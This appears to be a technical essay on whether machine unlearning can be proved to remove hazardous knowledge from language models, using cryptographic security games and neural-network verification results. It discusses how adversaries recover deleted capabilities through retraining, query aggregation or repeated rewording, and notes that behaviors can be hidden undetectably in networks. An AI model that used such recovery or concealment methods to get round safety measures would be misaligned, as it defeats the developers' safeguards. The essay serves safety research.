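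Removing information can slow recovery in practice. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model against decoders at several layers at once, so that none of them could extract the forgotten answers. After an attacker retrained the model on a few of the forgotten news articles, it reproduced 61% less of their wording and 19% less of their content than a model treated with SAM, a method designed to resist relearning.

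To guarantee slow recovery, a developer would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at every step of every allowed attack. Rosati and colleagues note that measuring at release how strongly a model responds to training isn't enough, since the response changes as the model learns. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) studies relearning time directly and proves bounds for one training method, gradient descent. Its proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which large language models don't have.

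## Defining absent knowledge relative to an adversary

A model with no information about a hazard can be quick to retrain, and a model that holds a recipe in encrypted form may be useless to an attacker. Cryptographers deal with a similar mismatch between the information present and what an adversary can do with it. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the recipient has the key to decrypt it. The ciphertext and the public key usually determine the message completely, since someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible key. The scheme still has *semantic security* if seeing the ciphertext barely improves an efficient adversary's ability to work out anything about the message.

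An equivalent definition uses a game in which the adversary picks two messages, a challenger encrypts one at random, and the adversary guesses which. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the adversary's *advantage* is how far their chance of winning exceeds one half. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is *negligible*, meaning it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the key gets longer. Encryption must use randomness, because otherwise the adversary could encrypt both messages with the public key and see which result matches the challenger's ciphertext.

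### A game for models

The same idea gives a definition of absent knowledge. Fix a task, such as making the fictional compound, and a threshold for what counts as success. Then fix the adversary's starting knowledge, access to the model and budget. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies open to that adversary, *M* the released model and *B* a baseline, such as a search engine. The advantage that the model gives is

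$$\mathrm{Adv}(M, B) = \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} P(A \text{ succeeds with } M) - \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} P(A \text{ succeeds with } B)$$

The knowledge is absent relative to *B* if this advantage is at most a small margin. The definition doesn't depend on how the model was made. A model that was trained on the recipe can pass if no adversary within the budget can extract it, and one that wasn't can fail if it can derive a recipe.

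The choice of task can reverse the conclusion about whether an adversary has gained knowledge. *Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013) describes a puzzle in which Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack of seven and Eve gets the last one. Alice publicly lists seven possible hands, including her own, chosen so that only her own has no card in common with Betty's. Betty can therefore identify Alice's hand, and she replies by naming Eve's card. Pucella concludes that Eve learns nothing about the other players' cards. That is true of any single card, since Eve still sees a one-half chance that Alice holds it. But Eve can rule out the three listed hands that contain her own card, so her chance of guessing Alice's whole hand rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4. Similarly, a model might not help with any single fact but still help someone put together a recipe.

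An attacker's prior knowledge matters because a model may give a novice a large advantage and an experienced chemist none. Lu and colleagues point out that the standard definition of certified deletion implicitly assumes an attacker who knows every retained record. Cohen and colleagues include prior knowledge explicitly in their deletion game. Their attacker starts with some side information and the output published before any deletion, then deletes records one group at a time and sees how the output changes. They compare this attacker with a simulator that gets the same starting material but none of the later outputs.

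A description of the adversary's access should include what the developer keeps secret. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) describes an image search system whose developer honors a deletion request by releasing the model without one removable branch. The attacker has all the released weights, knows the deletion procedure and may train models for comparison. An attacker who also obtained the missing branch would recover the deleted capability by design, so an attack is hard to interpret unless the developer has specified what is released and what is withheld.

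The result also depends on the adversary's budget. With an unlimited budget, the adversary might succeed without the model, so the advantage would be zero and any model would pass. With a budget of five minutes, the adversary would fail with or without the model, so any model would pass again. A developer could pick a budget that gives the desired result, so a convincing test would cover a range of budgets.

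### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a novice with a laboratory and a month can make the compound with probability 0.02 unaided and 0.10 with a search engine. The developer tolerates an advantage of up to 0.05. The table uses invented numbers to compare two models. One is a capable model from which the developer has deleted all the recipe documents. The other is a small model that memorized the recipe from a public web page.

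| Baseline | Capable model after deletion (novice succeeds with probability 0.30) | Small model that memorized the recipe (novice succeeds with probability 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.28 above baseline, fails | 0.09 above baseline, fails |
| Search engine | 0.20 above baseline, fails | 0.01 above baseline, passes |
| Filtered version of the same model | 0.02 above baseline of 0.28, passes | 0.08 above baseline of 0.03, fails |

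The capable model passes only when compared with its filtered version, because most of its help comes from general chemistry knowledge and reasoning, which the deletion left in place. The small model repeats what the novice could have found online, so it passes only when compared with the search engine.

A filtered model is the right baseline for finding out what particular documents contributed. It is also a common standard in research on removing capabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) says the gold standard is often an "oracle model", trained on data from which all content directly related to the unwanted capability has been perfectly filtered. But a safety team that uses this baseline must assume the oracle is harmless, which is the source premise again.

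Certified removal provides a proof for the filtered baseline because it bounds the released model's chance of passing any test relative to the retrained reference's. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta near 0, the novice's 0.28 could rise to at most 0.31. This bound holds for adversaries with any amount of computing power, as long as they have no access to the model from before the deletion. No comparable theorem is known for the other two baselines.

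The search engine seems the most relevant baseline for deciding whether to release a model, though a fair comparison would give the novice the search engine both with and without the model. But if the baseline also includes every model already on the market, it can rise with each release. Under a margin of 0.05, five developers in turn could each add 0.04 to the novice's probability of success and pass, while that probability rose from 0.10 to 0.30. A fixed margin can also hide a large relative change. An increase from 0.001 to 0.01 is well within the same margin, but if 1,000 people try, the expected number of successes goes from one to ten.

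### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines deletion as a cryptographic game. The adversary knows the training and unlearning algorithms, chooses the training data, receives the trained model and then picks a forget set. The challenger produces two models, one by unlearning the forget set and one by retraining without it, and hands them over in random order. The adversary must tell which is which, either from the weights (the white-box version) or from queries alone (the black-box version). A method achieves *computational unlearning* if no efficient adversary wins with probability more than negligibly above one half.

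A method that passed would also satisfy the earlier definition against the filtered baseline, at least for tasks where a computer can quickly check success. An adversary who did noticeably better at such a task with the unlearned model could use the task to tell the two models apart. Failing the game is much weaker evidence that hazardous knowledge remains, because the models may differ in some harmless way.

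Some simple methods pass, such as deleting an example from a nearest-neighbor classifier's stored list. But Brimhall and colleagues prove that if training involves randomness, no deterministic unlearning method can pass. The adversary can run the method on the original model and look for the match, as they could against deterministic encryption.

This result rules out Guo and colleagues' Newton update when training includes random noise, because the update is deterministic. Their certificate remains valid, since it concerns an attacker who sees only the model left after deletion. The adversary would win this game even against an update that exactly reproduced the distribution of retrained models, but would learn only which procedure produced the model. Brimhall and colleagues accept that a tight certificate may be a good alternative when the adversary doesn't have the original model.

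Brimhall and colleagues also consider a developer who keeps the original model and uses differential privacy to add fresh noise to its answers. This passes the black-box game only if epsilon and delta are negligible. But the adversary may choose almost any forget set, and they extend the argument to the entire training set. The original model then has to be indistinguishable from an untrained one, which makes it useless. By group privacy, an epsilon of 2<sup>−128</sup> for one record grows to only about 3 × 10<sup>−33</sup> for a million records, so all the training data together have almost no effect on the answers. A useful model has to depend on its training data by more than a negligible amount, so the cryptographic threshold seems too strict here. Brimhall and colleagues suggest allowing a bounded advantage as one possible relaxation.

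Experiments applied the game to four unlearning methods, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. On noisy copies of the forgotten images, the unlearned models' answers stayed closer to the original model's than the retrained models' answers did. Several methods also pushed membership inference scores below those of a retrained model, and this overcorrection made the unlearned model identifiable.

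The adversary won more than 60% of the time at every forget set size, and always won when the forget set was a whole class. The adversary also won every time, at all five noise levels tested, against certified deep unlearning, which extends the Newton update to neural networks. These last wins don't refute that method's certificate, because the adversary also had the original model.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, give the adversary less. They hand over one unlearned model and some examples, which come either from the forget set or from a test set that played no part in training. The adversary guesses which. Tu and colleagues average the result over data splits in which the two sets trade places, so that any bias toward particular examples cancels out. Retraining then gives every adversary an advantage of exactly zero, and certified removal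 limits the advantage to

$$2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right)$$

With a delta of 0, this is about 0.10 for an epsilon of 0.1, and it stops being informative once epsilon reaches 1.1.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights most important to the forgotten examples, did well in this game. The strongest attacks that Tu and colleagues tried had an advantage of 0.11 against it on CIFAR-10. But Brimhall and colleagues' adversary, who also had the original model, could reliably identify models treated with the same method. Whether a method resists attack therefore depends heavily on what the attacker has access to.

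Even when the developer had done no unlearning, the same attacks had an advantage of only 0.41. Tu and colleagues attribute this partly to the weakness of existing attacks. Their quality measure is based on the advantage of the best efficient adversary, which nobody can calculate, so they substitute the best attack they know. A low measured advantage can therefore mean that the unlearning worked or that the attacks are weak.

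Passing either game would still leave open which documents to delete, a problem that Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge for knowledge about weapons.

### Information spread over many answers

An adversary may learn something dangerous from answers that are each harmless. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call someone who does this an *inferential adversary* and measure success by how the adversary's beliefs change. Suppose a question has one correct answer that the adversary shouldn't learn. If the adversary gives that answer probability $p_0$ before using the model and $p_1$ after a series of queries, the *impermissible information leakage* is

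$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The logarithm alone would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 the same as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final belief gives 1.98 nats for the larger rise and 0.02 for the smaller one. If a question has several dangerous answers, the leakage is the sum over all of them. The sum excludes harmless answers, so an adversary who becomes certain of one has received a lot of mutual information but no dangerous knowledge.

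A system meets Glukhov and colleagues' standard if the expected leakage stays below a chosen limit for every starting belief in a specified collection and every set of *k* queries. The baseline is the adversary's belief before the queries, so this is a version of the comparison with having no model. The leakage depends heavily on the starting belief. Someone who becomes certain of an answer they had given a one-in-a-million chance gains 13.8 nats, while someone who had given it a 50% chance gains 0.69.

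Enforcing the limit can make a model much less useful. The simplest mechanism gives the real answer with some probability and a blank otherwise. If a single answer could leak 2 nats in the worst case and the limit is 0.1 nats, the model can give the real answer only 5% of the time. Splitting the limit evenly over ten queries lowers this to 0.5%, even in the favorable case where the leaks add up. Innocent users who ask the same questions get blank answers just as often.

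Finding the worst case is also difficult because the number of possible combinations of queries grows very quickly. A limit on queries doesn't protect an open-weight model, which users can query as often as they like.

### A general security game

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) puts many kinds of attack into one game. Flags record whether the adversary can see the weights, query the model, alter its training data or change the context supplied with the prompt. The adversary wins by getting a result that is incorrect, useless or harmful. The game excludes trivial wins, such as training the model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

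The baseline is the system's failure rate without an attack. If the system is guaranteed to give a valid result at least 95% of the time in ordinary use, and an adversary can make it fail 12% of the time, the adversary's advantage is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07.

This works for measuring robustness but can give absurd results for hazards. Suppose a model recites the recipe to anyone who asks. An ordinary request for the recipe then always produces an invalid result, so the guaranteed success rate is 0%. No adversary can lower that rate further, so the model counts as secure. A small advantage is therefore reassuring only if the failure rate in ordinary use is also low.

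Villa and colleagues state that nobody can write a program that decides validity, but they prove that security can be built up from parts. If one component generates answers that meet one criterion, and another reliably rejects those that violate a second criterion, the combined system meets both. A developer could try to pair a helpful model with a filter for hazardous answers in this way, but would first have to prove that each part is secure. Villa and colleagues think the filter may have to be about as complex as the model it checks.

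### Recovery cost as a budget

An adversary who has the weights can retrain the model, so their budget can be measured in training updates. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a certificate against one specified attack from a robust certificate, which must hold for a whole class of attacks. The class might include different ways of adjusting the step size, or rewriting the weights without changing the model's outputs. A robust certificate of 1,000 updates would prove that no attack in the class restores the capability with fewer.

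In the game, the knowledge would then be absent for any adversary limited to that class and to fewer than 1,000 updates, provided the adversary could not succeed in some other way. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates, so the budget needs a separate entry for any preparation. The definition can also require the adversary to keep the model useful for other tasks, since a ruined model might be of little help in a laboratory.

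Because the assumed attacker already has the hazardous examples, a certificate could overstate the risk from someone who must first find or produce them, but still be correct for a state laboratory with its own data.

A certificate requires a lower limit on the resources an adversary needs to recover the knowledge, but experiments give only upper limits. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* notes that recent studies treat resistance to retraining as the main test of robust unlearning. These tests are worth running because a single recovery with few resources disproves a claim of resistance, but passing any number of them doesn't prove the claim.

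### Output control for a passive user

A guarantee is much easier to obtain when the user isn't trying to defeat it. Alkhatib and colleagues, who object to retraining as a standard, propose limits on a model's outputs for two fixed distributions of inputs. One distribution represents what the model should retain and the other what it should forget. Let *a* be 1 if an answer meets a standard that the developer chooses, and 0 if it doesn't. A model satisfies (α, β)-*output control* if

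$$P_{\text{retain}}(a = 1) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{forget}}(a = 0) \ge \beta$$

If α is 0.05 and β is 0.8, a classifier must be right on at least 95% of retained inputs and wrong on at least 80% of forgotten ones. When the forgotten subject is hazardous, *a* = 1 must mean that an answer is accurate or useful to the person asking. If it meant "harmless", the condition on forgotten inputs would require the model to give harmful answers about that subject.

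A developer can check both conditions by sampling, without a retrained reference model. If a model gets all 300 randomly drawn hazardous questions wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than 1% of such questions correctly. Sampling is enough because the adversary's only strategy is to draw a question at random and ask it.

Alkhatib and colleagues' ImageNet experiment illustrates that whether knowledge counts as absent can depend heavily on the standard used. After retraining, the classifier's top choice was right for only 33% of the forgotten images, but its sets of plausible labels still contained the true label for 92% of them.

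The retrained model satisfies the second condition for any β up to 0.67 if success means that the classifier's top choice is right, but fails it for any β above 0.08 if success means that the set contains the true label. A set of three labels would be a real help to someone who could test each one with little effort, while a set of 500 would be nearly useless.

The sampling argument assumes that users' questions resemble those the developer tested. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that people who deliberately probe the forgotten material can break this assumption, but they consider the problem manageable with statistical methods designed for changing distributions. Such methods can help when the change is known or limited, but a hostile user can search for whatever wording works best.

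Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets the right answer to a hazardous question. The model satisfies the second condition with a β of 0.999, but a user who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. Once someone finds a wording that works, they can share it so that others succeed on the first try. Output control is therefore a reasonable standard for preventing accidental disclosure, such as a model revealing a private address unprompted, but a poor one for stopping someone who wants a weapon.

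### The missing lower bound

The table lists what each definition assumes and what a developer would still have to prove before using it to claim that a hazardous capability is absent.

| Definition | What the adversary has | Baseline | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified removal | The released model and unlimited computing power | Retrained model | That the retrained model is harmless |
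| Computational unlearning | Both models, the original model and the training data | Retrained model | That no efficient adversary can tell the models apart, and that the retrained model is harmless |
| Impermissible information leakage | A fixed number of queries | The adversary's own earlier belief | A limit on leakage over every combination of queries |
| Villa and colleagues' security game | Whatever access the flags allow | Failure rate without an attack | That each component is secure and rarely fails in ordinary use |
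| Recovery cost | The weights and hazardous examples | A stated number of updates | That no attack in the class needs fewer |
| Output control | One randomly drawn question at a time | Fixed error rates | Anything about questions that the user chooses |

Most of these gaps exist because no one has proved that *every* adversary in some class fails. Cryptographers seldom have an unconditional proof of that kind either. Instead, they show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem, which they assume is hard. The problem can turn out to be easier than assumed, as the 2026 attack on the signature scheme HAWK showed, but the assumption is precise and many experts have tried to refute it.

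No such assumption is known for hazardous capabilities. It would have to connect the difficulty of getting a working recipe out of a model, or training one back in, to a problem that researchers already have good reason to think is hard. Pucella, writing about security in general, argued that further progress would require a deeper understanding of what agents with limited resources can know.

If a model's hazardous knowledge is in a removable branch, the developer could encrypt the branch and keep the key. Under existing cryptographic assumptions, an efficient adversary could not read the encrypted branch, but the encryption would not limit what the adversary could work out using the rest of the model.

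## Why the absence of a capability resists proof

Even with an exact definition of absent knowledge, nobody has proved that a general-purpose language model lacks a hazardous capability. The reasons researchers give range from the logic of the claim to the limits of computers. Some are weaker than they sound, and one implies that the claim is sometimes false rather than just hard to prove.

### One prompt against all prompts

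To prove that a model can recite a recipe, someone has to find one prompt that works. To prove that it can't, someone has to establish that every prompt fails. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) writes a claim of this kind as

$$\forall w \in D: \; R(M(w)) = 1$$

where *D* is the set of possible prompts, *M*(*w*) is the model's answer to the prompt *w*, and *R* is 1 if the answer is acceptable.

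A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10<sup>100</sup> different prompts of 20 tokens. A tester who only sends prompts and reads answers would have to try all of them to prove that the model never recites a hazardous recipe. If one prompt remains untried, a model that recites the recipe only for that prompt has given the same answers as a model that never recites it.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for *verifiers*, programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. When two verifiers disagree, the organizers run the network on the input reported to violate the property and see whether it does. They have no equally simple way to check a report that no such input exists, though they eventually want verifiers to supply proofs.

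There are too many possible prompts to prove by testing that a model lacks a capability, but another kind of proof may still be possible. Mathematicians routinely prove claims about infinitely many cases. Fermat's Last Theorem covers every choice of positive integers, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. A proof about a model would have to be based on its weights instead of its answers.

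### No formula for hazardous help

A proof also needs an exact rule for *R*, which engineers can write for some networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks score five options and choose the one with the lowest score. Under one rule, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more.

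Nobody has a comparable formula that separates hazardous help from ordinary science. Villa and colleagues hold that no program can decide whether an answer is valid, but they assume such a rule to build their theory. They illustrate the difficulty with an assistant that, when asked about the user's next meeting, replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless.

One way around this is to use a second network as a judge. In one set of contest problems, a network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. Verifiers treat the two as a single network and check whether the estimate is close to the requested distance. The winning verifier settled 20 of 21 such problems. A developer could similarly define hazardous help as whatever a judge model flags. The rule would be exact, but the proof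 would not cover a recipe that the judge fails to recognize.

Another set of problems is closer to language. Its designers took sentences, including medical questions people might ask a chatbot, and generated paraphrases of each. They turned every paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers and, for each sentence, drew the smallest box containing all its paraphrases. Verifiers then checked whether a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them the classifier failed somewhere in the box. Even a successful proof would not cover a new paraphrase outside the box.

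A developer can write an exact rule for some arbitrary details, such as "the output never contains these ten digits". But a model could satisfy that rule and still reveal the digits in reverse order or spelled out as words. This obstacle is one of the most serious because faster computers don't help with it.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints a certain recipe. If some programs have such a property and others don't, the property is non-trivial, and no algorithm can correctly decide for *every* program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover facts about how a program is written, such as its length.

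Suppose a detector could tell whether any given program ever prints the recipe. For any program *h*, one could write a new program that runs *h* silently to the end and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe exactly when *h* finishes, so the detector could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so no such detector can exist.

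*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes that nobody can guarantee alignment in general, partly because of undecidability. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues from Rice's theorem that no algorithm can certify a highly general AI infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time.

But the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. Some individual programs are easy to verify. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print a recipe. A developer who wants to release one model needs a proof about only that model.

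A language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its prompts and answers is also a finite object. It has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes, so a computer could in principle try them all. The obstacle is then the amount of computation required. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend that developers design AI systems so that they always halt, and build in the desired property from the start. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that each fixed, finite system is decidable, but argues that the impossibility still applies to a verifier that must cover all finite systems, or one that must predict whether a system will stay safe after modifying itself. Self-modification would matter for a system that keeps retraining itself after release, since a proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones.

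*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines whether any input makes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, give a chosen output. It proves that this question is undecidable for some idealized transformers but becomes decidable once input length is limited. Even when such questions are decidable, the memory needed to answer them can grow exponentially with the size of the network, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* for transformers with fixed numerical precision.

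A model that can run code, save files and continue indefinitely comes closer to the setting of Rice's theorem, because with enough memory it can carry out any computation. Real computers have finite memory, though, and an operator can stop the system after a fixed number of steps. The more practical problem is that the proof would also have to cover the tools and websites the model can reach, which can change after the proof is finished.

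### The cost of checking a network

Many networks use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Katz and colleagues proved that even a basic problem about such networks is *NP-complete*, namely deciding whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that a list of clauses, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", all hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLUs can compute each clause from its three terms:

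$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all *n* clauses, so it can output *n* only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. As with finding the smallest hitting set, there is probably no method that is always fast.

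An input that breaks a rule is itself a short proof that the rule can be broken, but most computer scientists believe that when no input breaks a rule, there is sometimes no short proof of that.

These are worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, and each ReLU can be on or off, so there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties, because their method could ignore most of the ReLUs.

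The annual contest for neural network verifiers gives an idea of what is possible now. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, 13 verifiers took part. The table shows how many questions the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it.

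| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to check | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Right label everywhere in a box around paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about advice to aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel value may change by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Photograph classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

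The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. The photograph classifier has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, but transformers combine numbers in more complicated ways. The transformers also had a time limit of only 100 seconds per question, so some unsettled questions may just need longer. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The transformer problems are a weak test of whether a verifier reports false proofs, because their designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample.

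A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times the size of the photograph classifier and 100,000 times the size of the transformers. A claim that a capability is absent is also much broader than what the verifiers checked, because it covers every text anyone might write rather than slight changes to one picture at a time. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can hide certain behaviors in a network so well that no efficient inspection will find them. No current method comes close to verifying a large language model, though none of these results proves that future methods will fail on a particular one.

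### Room for a recipe

A small enough model may have no room for dangerous knowledge. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

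At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store

$$7 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 25 \text{ billion bits}$$

A ten-page laboratory protocol has about 30,000 characters. Good compression software can compress it to about 80,000 bits, a little under three bits per character. The model has room for more than 300,000 such protocols, so its storage limit can't rule out that it contains one.

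The largest model in the main capacity measurements had 6.9 million parameters, so applying the figure to one with 7 billion means extrapolating by a factor of about 1,000. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, and at that capacity a 7-billion-parameter model could still hold 70,000 protocols. Earlier estimates cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the capacity argument would rule out the protocol only in models with fewer than about 22,000 parameters, which are far too small to be useful assistants.

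A model can store very little of the average training document. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If it divided its capacity evenly, each token would get about 0.002 bits and a ten-page protocol about 13 bits. But models don't divide their capacity evenly, and a protocol that appears many times in the data could take up much more. A model may also need to store much less than the full text. In the earlier example of a recipe with five unknown settings, the settings take only 17 bits.

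Shrinking a model could even make deletion less effective. Morris and colleagues found that once the training data exceed a model's capacity, the model memorizes less about individual examples and learns more general patterns. Those patterns are harder to remove by deleting documents than isolated facts are.

### When permitted skills are enough

The obstacles so far make a true claim of absence hard to prove. A different argument implies that the claim can be false for any model that is useful enough:

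1. A certain set of skills is sufficient for the hazardous task.
2. Each skill has legitimate uses, so the developer keeps them all.
3. A model that has all the skills can combine them.

If these premises hold, the model has the capability, and no deletion method can remove it without also removing some permitted skill, even with better verification.

The weakest premise in practice is that the model can combine its skills. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the task only 12% of the time. A model can therefore have every skill the task requires and still usually fail. But this protection is temporary, because at 99% per step the success rate rises to 82%. A developer who makes a model more reliable at ordinary work could create the hazardous capability without adding any hazardous data. A user who can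 check each step and ask again could also succeed with a much less reliable model.

The permitted skills may also not be enough if the task needs an arbitrary detail, such as the temperature at which a compound decomposes. And a developer could give up a skill, such as advanced virology, despite its legitimate uses.

The argument seems strongest in computer security, where the models that broke into AISI's test network relied mostly on ordinary professional knowledge. It seems weaker for laboratory work that depends on details found in only a few documents.

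### Where proof succeeds

A model's design can sometimes make absence easy to prove. The collision-avoidance networks can only output one of five pieces of advice, so they can't output a recipe whatever their weights are. Melo and colleagues recommend building the property into the architecture, and this is the simplest way to do so. Models that write free text don't have this protection.

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied small transformers trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They worked out how the networks did this and used that explanation to prove minimum levels of accuracy without checking every input. Nobody has a comparably complete explanation of a large language model, and there may be no short explanation of why a particular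 model never produces a hazardous recipe.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research program that aims to prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier could check each plan before anyone carries it out, so no one would have to prove anything about the weights. The AI might still have a dangerous capability, but the verifier would block plans that use it.

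Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or specification for hazards that involve biology and human behavior. Gumbau Mezquita argues that related ways of containing AI all sacrifice the system's generality, a limit on how long verification takes, or the exactness of the guarantee. That sacrifice may be acceptable for a specialized system. The 2026 contest included networks that predict how electricity grids operate, with rules about power flows and voltages, and the winner settled 68 of 69 questions about them. The approach offers less for a general assistant, and it offers no protection if someone downloads the weights and runs them without the verifier.

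The most impressive recent progress is in ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. Some of the proofs establish that a test program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. That is a claim about all inputs, like the claim that no prompt produces a recipe.

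AI models suit this work because nobody has to trust them. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) points out that a small, reliable program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the AI can try again. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) makes the same point about the intermediate facts that a long proof needs, which often take people a lot of work to find. AI is also helping to build tools for verifying neural networks. Two people used Claude Code to write Vibecheck, the contest's second-placed verifier, in two months.

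Making proofs easier to produce removes only some of the obstacles. "No hazardous help" lacks an exact definition, unlike "no memory error", and Kleppmann expected writing the specification to become the hard part. Programmers usually have a reason to believe their code is safe, which a proof can make explicit. If attempting the proof exposes a bug, they can fix it and try again, as Claude did with some of the libraries. But nobody designed a language model's weights to avoid a particular recipe, and if a verifier found a prompt that produced it, the developer would again face the problem of removing the knowledge.

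Developers could more easily verify the ordinary software around a model. They might prove that every answer passes through a filter, or that a model in a test environment can't reach the internet. Both properties have exact definitions, and both can hold even if the model has a hazardous capability.
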